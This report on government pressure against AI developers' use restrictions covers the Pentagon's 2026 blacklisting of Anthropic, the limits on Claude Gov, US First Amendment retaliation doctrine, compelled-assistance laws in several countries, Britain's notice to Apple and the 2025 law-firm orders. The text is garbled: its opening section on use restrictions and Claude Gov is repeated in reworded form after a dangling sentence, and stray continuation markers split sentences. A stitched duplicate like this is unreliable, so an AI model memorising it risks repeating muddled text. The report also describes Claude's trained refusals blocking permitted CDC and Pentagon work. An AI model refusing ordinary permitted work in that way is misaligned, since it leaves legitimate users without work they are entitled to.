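# How governments pressure AI companies to drop limits on use

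## What use restrictions are and how a government can push against them

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, limit what customers may do with the models as a condition of buying access. These limits are called use restrictions. Some concern governments in particular, such as bans on mass surveillance or on weapons that kill without human control.

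A customer who dislikes a restriction can accept it, bargain over it or go elsewhere. A government can also make laws, grant licences and open investigations. A lever is any power or threat that a government can use to change a company's conduct. The best-known use of levers against an AI developer began in early 2026. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop its last two restrictions on military use.

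### Where a restriction can sit

The simplest place to put a use restriction is the contract, usually in a usage policy that customers accept when they sign up. Judge Rita Lin described how this works for Claude in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), an August order in one of two lawsuits over the blacklisting. Users agree not to use Claude for certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Such a clause does not affect the model while it runs. If a customer breaks it, the vendor can complain, end the service or sue, but only after learning of the breach.

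A vendor can also train the model to refuse. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court's September ruling in the second lawsuit. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as weighing helpfulness against harm. Trained limits apply wherever the model is used and need no supervision, but they are imprecise. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Such refusals are fairly likely when an agency that studies pathogens uses a model trained not to help make biological weapons. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the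 problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

The remaining place to apply restrictions is in separate monitoring software, which checks requests as they come in and can intervene when one looks harmful. Anthropic's commercial service has real-time safeguards of this sort. Their effectiveness depends on the vendor's access to the traffic, and a military customer with classified networks has strong reasons to deny that access.

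### How the restrictions on Claude Gov worked

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security customers. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to a March 2026 court order (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic announced the models that June, and *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that they could operate in top secret environments.

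All three kinds of limit were looser in this version, but none was gone. On training, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertised that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Judge Lin found that the monitoring software on Claude Gov gave each prompt (a user's request to the model) a risk score and recorded the score. Anthropic could not read the scores, and the software could not block a request or change how the model behaved.

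Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was shorter than its commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic later refused to drop these two bans. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

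Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and from then on it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, because a new version means a newly trained model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before they let it in. The government offered no evidence against this account. So if an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift the location records of millions of Americans, Anthropic would not have been alerted. The ban gave the company a right to object, but it could use that right only if it found out some other way.

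Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, instead emphasized that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks", and that these restrictions had stopped work for government users more than once. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. In the majority's view, the restrictions and the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

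I would not read the two accounts as flatly contradictory.

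## What use restrictions are and how a government can push against them

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, sell access to them on the condition that customers follow use restrictions. These are limits on what customers may do with the models. Some restrictions, such as bans on mass surveillance or on weapons that kill without human control, matter to governments in particular.

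A customer who dislikes a restriction can accept it, bargain over it or go elsewhere. A government can do all of that, and it can also make laws, grant licences and open investigations. A lever is any power or threat a government can use to change a company's conduct. In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop its last two restrictions on military use.

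### Where a restriction can sit

The simplest place to put a use restriction is the contract, usually through a usage policy that customers accept when they sign up. Judge Rita Lin described how this works for Claude in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), an August order in one of two lawsuits over the blacklisting. Users agree to avoid certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Such a clause has no effect on the model while it runs. The vendor can complain, end the service or sue, but only after it learns of a breach.

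A vendor can also train the model to refuse. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in the other lawsuit, Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles on matters like weighing helpfulness against harm. Trained limits apply wherever the model is used and need no supervision, but they are imprecise. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

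Finally, a company can enforce use restrictions with separate monitoring software that checks activity as it happens and can intervene when something looks harmful. Anthropic's commercial service has such safeguards. They require access to the customer's traffic, which a military customer on classified networks has good reason to deny.

### How the restrictions on Claude Gov worked

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security customers. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to the March 2026 court order in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. When Anthropic announced the models that June, Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that they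 could operate in top secret environments.

Anthropic loosened all three kinds of limit for Claude Gov. On training, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertised that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". On monitoring, Judge Lin found that the software on Claude Gov did little more than record a risk score for users' requests. Anthropic could not read the scores, and the software could not block a request or change how the model behaved.

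Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also more permissive than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions Anthropic later refused to give up. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

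Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. After that, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot patch the model the way a software firm patches a program. An update requires a newly trained model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before they accept it. The government offered no evidence against this account. So if an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift the location records of millions of Americans, Anthropic would not have been alerted. The company had a right to object under its ban on such use, but it could have done so only if it had found out some other way.

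Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks", and that these restrictions had stopped work for government users more than once. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. In the majority's view, the Pentagon could not be certain that Claude would perform as needed.

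The two accounts are partly compatible, because Judge Lin was describing clauses in a contract, while the appeals court was also describing the model's training. No technical barrier specifically enforced the ban on mass surveillance. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had told the courts that training makes Claude respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom", and a model trained that way might still refuse a request that came close to what the ban covered. There is little evidence that such refusals hampered the Pentagon. The CDC's refusals came from the commercial model, and Anthropic presented evidence in California, which the government did not rebut, that official customers had only ever praised Claude's performance.

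A vendor can remove a contractual limit by agreeing to new terms, but it needs a new model to change a limit that was trained in. An "any lawful use" term lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the vendor's own policy, but it doesn't change how the model was trained to behave.

A contract clause can still trouble a military customer when no technical measure enforces it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) pointed to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the vendor of a mission-critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Even if the model works perfectly, a commander has a problem if they must wonder whether a use breaches the contract and how the vendor will respond. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei answered that the company's limits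 came from knowing where its models fail, and that it had never objected to particular military operations.

### Customer and sovereign

An agency that dislikes a vendor's terms ordinarily buys from someone else. American law gives agencies broad freedom to do so, and Judge Lin cited a 1940 Supreme Court case, *Perkins v. Lukens Steel*, for the Pentagon's broad authority to choose its contractors. Anthropic did not dispute this authority. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May 2026 that the government could simply not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

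A government acts as a sovereign when it uses a power that no customer has. A supermarket chain, for example, can drop a supplier but cannot fine it, order it to deliver, or forbid all other shops from stocking its goods.

Courts treat the two capacities differently. The leading case is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996, text on FindLaw). Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and criticised its board of commissioners at meetings and in local newspapers over landfill rates and other matters. In 1991 the board voted two to one to end his contract. Umbehr sued for retaliation, which in US constitutional law means punishing a person or company for protected speech. Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, protects contractors from losing an existing government contract in retaliation for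 protected speech.

To be protected, the contractor must show that its speech on a matter of public concern motivated the termination. Having criticised the officials beforehand is not enough. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway. Even if speech was the reason, a court weighs the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services, and defers to the government's reasonable view of what those services need. The justices took this balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which concerned a public employee.

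That deference applies when the government acts as a customer. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that if the board had used sovereign power against Umbehr for his political speech, it would have had to show that its action was "narrowly tailored to serve a compelling governmental interest". That test is much harder to meet, so the outcome of a case can depend on whether a court thinks the government acted as a customer or as a sovereign.

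The ruling has limits that matter for AI companies. It covers the ending of an existing commercial relationship, and the justices left open whether it also protects bidders for new contracts. It protects a contractor's speech but doesn't entitle the contractor to its preferred terms. The courts in the Anthropic cases disagreed over whether the government had punished the company for refusing a contract clause or for publicly defending its refusal. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented with Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the matter was better left to legislatures, whose detailed procurement rules could draw distinctions that the "blunt instrument" of a constitutional ban could not.

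Officials can also pressure a company through the firms it deals with. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had threatened the insurance market Lloyd's with sanctions unless it cut its ties with the group. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Vullo was free to criticise the association but could not "threaten enforcement actions" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2024) against firms she regulated to suppress its advocacy. The Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* recounts the principle that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". Justice Sonia Sotomayor built on a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that pressed distributors to drop certain books.

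Courts have to separate attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce", as the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) put it, which is difficult because officials seldom present their threats as threats. In *Vullo*, the justices decided only that the association's allegations were enough for a lawsuit, and sent the case back without finding that Vullo had done what it alleged. Still, the ruling applies to officials who misuse powers they legitimately hold, a danger that Truth on the Market's *Vullo and the Dangers of Government Coercion Over Speech* (2024) stressed. For example, a regulator with the authority to open an investigation may not use it to punish someone for their views.

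Both rulings are American and concern speech. They offer little help to a company when a government orders it to supply something for reasons unrelated to anything the company has said.

### The levers

| Lever | What the government does | Could a private customer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from procurement | Declines to buy, ends a contract, or makes an "any lawful use" term a condition of sale | Yes, for its own purchases |
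| Designation | Formally finds that a supplier endangers government systems, and shuts it out of them | No, though a customer can stop buying |
| Compulsion | Orders a company to supply its product, or to help with surveillance or access to data | No |
| Export licensing | Grants, delays or refuses permission to sell a product abroad, or attaches conditions | No |
| Regulatory action | Opens an investigation, holds up a merger or withholds a licence | No |
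| Jawboning | Presses a company informally, in public or in private, without a legal order | Partly: anyone can complain, but officials have state power behind them |

Exclusion and designation are the hardest to tell apart because both can end with the government using another vendor. A supply-chain-risk designation goes further because it can stop contractors from using the supplier in their government work. Two statutes authorize it. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 gives the Pentagon this power over national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the Pentagon and other agencies a similar but broader power. Under either statute, officials must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". An agency that merely prefers a competitor does not need to make that finding.

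When a company refuses to supply a product the government wants, the government can try to compel it by law. The main American example is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders. Other laws require companies to help the state carry out surveillance or gain access to data, a duty known as compelled technical assistance.

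The two questions for each lever are whether a government threatened or used it against an AI developer and whether the restriction survived. Threats count because they can work without any formal step. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, threatened Anthropic with both designation and the Defense Production Act at a single meeting. Sometimes a company changes its conduct to please a government before receiving any threat or order. This anticipatory compliance makes it hard to prove that the government caused the change.

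Winning in court does not guarantee that a restriction survives. Even if a judge strikes down a designation, the government can take its business elsewhere, leaving the restriction in the vendor's policy but no longer governing any military use. A company can also give up the clause to keep the customer. And if the vendor cannot see the prompts, as with Claude Gov, the customer may ignore a restriction that remains in the contract.

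## Laws that compel companies to give technical help, 1977 to 2026

Governments were ordering private companies to help with investigations long before companies sold access to language models. None of the five laws below mentions AI. Governments wrote them for telephones, email and cloud storage, or in terms general enough to cover almost anything. But most of them define the companies they cover broadly enough to include AI providers, which store what their users type, much as email companies do.

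### The All Writs Act

The oldest of the five, the All Writs Act of 1789, lets US federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". A writ is a formal court order. The act doesn't specify who can receive one or what it can require, so the limits come from case law, mainly the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977).

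In March 1976 the FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business on East 14th Street in New York. A judge authorised agents to attach pen registers to two telephone lines and ordered New York Telephone to help, at the FBI's expense. Pen registers record the numbers dialled but not the conversation. The company told the agents where the wires were but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to install the devices out of sight. The agents searched the neighbourhood for four days and found nowhere to run their own cables without alerting the gamblers.

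The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority gave three main reasons, which later courts have treated as a test:

- The company was close enough to the matter, because the suspects were using its lines and it was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public.
- The FBI could not do the job without it.
- The burden was small, since the company already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud.

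Justice Byron White added that "unreasonable burdens may not be imposed". South Carolina Public Radio (2016) quoted the passage when the act returned to the news four decades later.

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a magistrate judge used the All Writs Act to order Apple to write software that would disable this feature, remove the delays between guesses and let a computer enter the guesses. The government's filing, which HackerNoon republished, described the act as "a residual source of authority" for orders that no other statute covers.

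Apple had already given the FBI the data it held. Apple objected that the software didn't exist, that writing it would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and that other investigators would soon ask for it too. Unlike New York Telephone, Apple was not a regulated utility. It also cited the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to make their systems capable of being wiretapped. Congress had not extended that duty to companies like Apple, and Apple argued that a court could not do so by writ.

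Apple argued that writing code is speech under the First Amendment, and courts had already given computer code some protection. Apple said that an order to write code it thought dangerous, and to sign that code cryptographically so that an iPhone would accept it, would therefore compel the company to speak against its beliefs. The government replied that the code was functional, would run on a single phone and would carry no message to the public.

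No court settled the San Bernardino dispute. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar order in a drug case. Zottola argued in *All Powerful?* (2021) that the San Bernardino demand failed the 1977 test. The law professors Robert Chesney and Steve Vladeck, quoted by the blogger Durusau, proposed a middle position in which a court could make a company help exploit existing weaknesses in its software but not create new ones.

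The act does not itself require secrecy, and Apple was free to argue its case in public, but judges can seal an order. A company can ask the judge to withdraw the order and then appeal, as New York Telephone did.

### Britain's technical capability notices

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly gives ministers much of the power that the FBI sought under an eighteenth-century statute. A technical capability notice requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, described the notices as secret orders to change a service so that the state can use its investigatory powers on it. A notice can require a company to remove encryption that it applied itself. Investigators still need a separate warrant or authorisation to access anyone's data.

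The definition of an operator includes foreign companies with British users, as well as services that help people create, manage or store communications. The minister must weigh the notice's cost and technical feasibility and find it necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must also approve it. The company can ask the minister for a review or go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. The company needs the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

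### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Another article lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law doesn't list the kinds of help, require a judge's approval or set up a special appeals process.

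Companies such as Huawei argue that Article 7 doesn't oblige anyone to build a back door. They point to the words "in accordance with the law" and to the law's separate promise to protect the rights of individuals and organisations. Critics answer that a Chinese company has no independent court in which to make that argument against the security services. Recipients of requests must keep them secret, so outsiders can't settle the dispute by counting cases.

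### Australia's Assistance and Access Act

Australia's 2018 act covers "designated communications providers", a category that includes anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in the country. It creates three instruments:

- A technical assistance request asks for voluntary help.
- A technical assistance notice compels help that the provider is already able to give.
- A technical capability notice compels the provider to build a new ability. The attorney-general issues it, with the agreement of the communications minister.

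The act forbids agencies from using any of these to make a provider build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or other electronic protection, or to stop the provider from fixing one. A weakness is systemic if it affects a whole class of technology, but not if the provider introduces it selectively into devices or services connected with a particular person. Even then, the help must not endanger the security of other people's information. Engineers have doubted that this distinction works in practice, because a tool built for one target's device often works on every device of the same model.

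Both kinds of notice must be reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible, and neither replaces a warrant where the law requires one. A company facing a capability notice can demand an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, and can seek judicial review. Anyone who discloses a request or notice without authorisation can face up to five years in prison.

### Section 702 and the wider definition of a provider

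Congress enacted section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through companies in the United States, without a court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies then send directives to those companies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

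A directive can order technical assistance as well as content, as the national security blog emptywheel noted. The provider must help in secret and with as little interference to its service as possible, and the government pays for the help. The provider can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, which can also order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it doesn't.

FISA Section 702 at first covered telephone carriers, email and cloud storage services, and other communications companies with access to messages. One company persuaded the surveillance court that its service fell outside the definition of an "electronic communication service provider", and the court of review agreed. Congress responded in April 2024 by expanding the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, according to the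 Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress exempted hotels and other public accommodation, homes, community facilities and places that serve food.

The Senate intelligence committee said it meant the change to cover only the type of company in the court case. Its statement in the Congressional Record, the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), called the number of such companies "extremely small" and promised reports to Congress every six months. The type is classified, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cited a New York Times report that it was data centres for cloud computing. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress in January, objected that the text covers "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". The objection is sound as far as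 the wording goes, because the statute does not include the committee's narrower intention. Restore the Fourth, a group opposed to mass surveillance, published a proposed amendment to limit the definition, and senators were still trying to narrow it with a bill in 2026.

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it to 12 June, when it lapsed, and had not renewed it as of 4 December. Collection continues under existing directives. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explained that these directives remain in force until their own expiry dates, as do the court's power to enforce them and the providers' protection from lawsuits. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March, which the Brennan Center calculated runs until 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need an individual order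 for each target, based on probable cause.

In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress takes office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and more than 25 civil society groups opposed renewing it quickly without major reforms, in particular a requirement to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the annual defence bill would include section 702.

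### Britain's notice to Apple

The most complete recent test of these laws involves Apple's Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature stores the encryption keys for most iCloud data, including device backups and photos, only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even with a valid warrant.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple a notice requiring it to keep the ability to read such data. Press reports said the demand covered users worldwide. Apple could not confirm this, but within weeks it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. Martin (2026) observed in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appeared to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. If so, the government got much of what it wanted in Britain without Apple writing a back door. But if Apple had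 to preserve access worldwide, withdrawing the feature in one country would not have been enough.

American officials objected to the demand's worldwide reach. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the British government had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second, aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's case because of a "change in circumstances", according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by Privacy International, one of the campaign groups that had brought their own claim. Apple filed a new challenge, which became public in August 2026. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin,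 2026) reported that the challenge was aimed at the narrower demand.

Much of the litigation has been about whether anyone may mention the notice. At a private hearing in March 2025, the government asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to keep even the existence of Apple's case secret, and the judges refused (*Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2025). The government kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that the notice exists, and in February 2026 the information regulator upheld that position in a decision on a freedom of information request (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

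The government's policy of secrecy failed in November, when three Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that it had given Apple a technical capability notice. According to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind some of the press reports, and concluded that confirmation would tell adversaries little they didn't already know. The notice's contents remain secret.

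The government argues that judges can already authorise entry to a criminal's home or the opening of a parcel, and that online data should be no different. A spokesperson said the notice only requires Apple to maintain help it has long given, and that such decisions do not belong "in the boardrooms of technology companies". Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. It also denies that the act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with privacy rights more than its purpose requires.

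The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Until then, new users in Britain cannot turn the feature on. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but in November Apple had still not given them a deadline.

### Three demands on an AI provider

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to the public, stores conversations for a month, and has trained its model to refuse to compile profiles of private individuals from their location records. A government could make three different demands of the company. The table gives the most plausible reading of each law. There is little or no public record of anyone applying these laws to an AI company, except to make it hand over stored chats in the United States.

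| Law | Hand over one user's stored chats | Monitor that user's prompts | Retrain the model to stop refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US All Writs Act | Rarely needed, since a warrant is enough | Possibly, to fill gaps in wiretap law | Doubtful |
| Section 702 | Likely, if the user is a foreigner abroad | Likely, for the same users | Very doubtful |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Likely, with a warrant | Likely; a notice could require the company to build the means | Doubtful |
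| Australia's 2018 act | Likely, as help with a warrant | Likely, on the same basis | Arguable |
| China's Article 7 | Yes, if intelligence agencies ask | Yes, likewise | The text sets no clear barrier |

**Stored chats.** The Stored Communications Act is the main American law on when providers must disclose customers' messages. Pfefferkorn (2026) argued in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the user's prompts and the model's replies count as the contents of communications, and that investigators therefore need a warrant to get them. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that what people send to a website is a communication, even though only a computer receives it.

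Federal investigators have acted in line with this view. In 2025 Homeland Security Investigations obtained the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. An undercover agent had been talking to the suspected administrator of several child abuse sites, who described using ChatGPT and repeated some prompts and replies. The agency did not know the person's identity, so it asked OpenAI to find the account behind those exchanges. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025), it also sought the user's other conversations, name, address and payment data. OpenAI produced a spreadsheet. *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), from the law firm Winston & Strawn, identified the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine. The FBI later used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

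The OpenAI warrant was narrow, because the prompt and the long replies could hardly have matched more than one account. Pfefferkorn worries that the same kind of search could return everyone who had asked about, say, a protest or an abortion. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, and the request must clearly identify the account. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Foreign intelligence orders are harder to track, because OpenAI is allowed to report them only in broad ranges, together with other national security requests.

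A court can sometimes make a company keep data that it would otherwise be unable to hand over. In the New York Times's civil lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to retain chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) reported that this duty ended in September 2025. Because OpenAI was a party to the lawsuit, the order is weak evidence of what a court could demand of a company that isn't a party to a case.

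American wiretap law lets a judge order a provider to help intercept messages in real time. CALEA requires telecommunications carriers to build in the means for interception, but it probably doesn't cover chatbots. A chatbot provider with no way to single out one user could therefore contest an order to create one, much as Apple contested an order to write software to help unlock an iPhone. But many AI companies already scan requests in real time for signs of misuse. That makes it harder for them to claim that helping would be an unreasonable burden, just as New York Telephone's own use of pen registers counted against it in 1977.

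The British government could order Anthropic to build any technical capability it lacked. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines communications to include signals between a person and a thing, which fits a prompt well. But Claude Gov runs on networks where Anthropic cannot see the prompts, so the company would have nothing to intercept unless someone changed the system.

The surveillance laws are a poor basis for ordering a company to retrain a model, because they exist to obtain information about a target. Section 702 covers help in acquiring communications, and a model's refusal to write a profile doesn't stop the government from acquiring anyone's messages. A British notice has the same limit, since it must serve the surveillance powers in the Investigatory Powers Act. To use the All Writs Act, the government would first need a case in which the model's refusal was obstructing a court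 order. The company could then argue, as Apple did, that it was being made to create something new. Its speech argument might be stronger than Apple's, since training shapes what a model writes, but courts have not settled whether that counts as the company's own expression.

Among the democracies, Australia is where it is hardest to say whether the law could force a company to remove a model's trained refusals. The kinds of help listed in the law include changing the characteristics of a service. The ban on systemic weaknesses may offer no defence, because it protects things like encryption and authentication, not trained refusals. An agency would still have to connect the change to a serious crime or to national security, and show that it was proportionate. That would be easier for a separate copy of the model, used in one investigation, than for the version that every customer uses.

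Most of these laws therefore do little to help a government that wants to use a model itself without the vendor's restrictions. When the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic in 2026, it relied instead on the Defense Production Act, which concerns the supply of goods and services.

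## The 2025 orders against law firms and universities

In 2025 the Trump administration sought influence over law firms' choice of clients and universities' choice of professors, which no American law lets the president control. It withdrew government benefits, or threatened to, and then offered relief to institutions that agreed to its terms. These disputes were not about AI, but the administration later used some of the same techniques against Anthropic.

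### How an order worked

After the 2024 election, Trump spoke of "a lot of law firms that we're going to be going after", according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) in favour of the firm WilmerHale. He began in February 2025 with a memorandum suspending the security clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted Trump. On 6 March he signed a much broader order against Perkins Coie, a firm with about 1,200 lawyers. Similar orders followed against Paul Weiss (14 March), Jenner & Block (25 March), WilmerHale (27 March) and Susman Godfrey (9 April).

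Judge Beryl Howell (2025), in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, went through the first of these orders section by section. Together with the deals that came later, it shows how the method worked:

1. The government names the target and its offence. The order accused Perkins Coie of "dishonest and dangerous activity", citing its work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and of racial discrimination in employment.
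2. It attacks several benefits at once. The order suspended the security clearances of everyone at the firm, restricted their access to federal buildings and told agencies not to hire them.
3. It puts pressure on the target's clients. Government contractors had to disclose any business they did with Perkins Coie, and agencies had to try to end contracts for which a contractor had hired the firm.
4. It accepts a settlement. Paul Weiss made a deal six days after its order, and Trump withdrew the order.

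The penalties had little connection to the alleged offence. The lawyers who commissioned opposition research on Trump in 2016 had all left Perkins Coie years before he signed the order. About 24 of the firm's employees held security clearances when he signed it, including two who needed them as military reservists, and none of them had worked on that research.

The third step threatened the firm's income most directly. Perkins Coie's fifteen largest clients brought in almost a quarter of its revenue, and all of them held or competed for federal contracts or subcontracts. They had to disclose any dealings with the firm, even on work unrelated to a government contract. Contractors could easily avoid this by hiring different lawyers.

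### The government's case

The administration's strongest argument concerned security clearances. Nobody has a right to one, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that deciding whom to trust with secrets belongs mainly to the executive. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026), the Justice Department's lawyer argued on appeal that courts could not review the revocation of a clearance even if the president had acted because of the holder's race or because the holder had refused to pay a $1 million bribe.

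The order's stated aim on contracts was to keep taxpayers' money from companies whose earnings "subsidize" racial discrimination and other conduct it condemned. The government also argued that the accusations in the order were the president's own speech, which Perkins Coie could not challenge in court. It said the firm had not identified any government contract of its own that was at risk, and that the challenge to the personnel rules came too early because agencies had not yet received guidance on them.

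Samuel Dewey of the Oversight Project, a conservative advocacy group, supported the orders. He said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight* that large firms had abandoned the tradition of serving clients regardless of ideology and now worked mainly for liberal causes. He wanted new orders that would address this across the profession. According to Law360's *Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr LLP v. Executive Office* (2026), other conservative groups told the appeals court that Perkins Coie had "unclean hands" because of its role in 2016.

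### The rulings and the appeal

Four firms sued, and each won a temporary court order within days. Four different judges then permanently blocked the executive orders against Perkins Coie on 2 May 2025, Jenner & Block on 23 May, WilmerHale on 27 May and Susman Godfrey on 27 June. George W. Bush had appointed two of the four judges. By the last of these rulings, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every court to consider a challenge had found "grave constitutional violations" and blocked the order in full.

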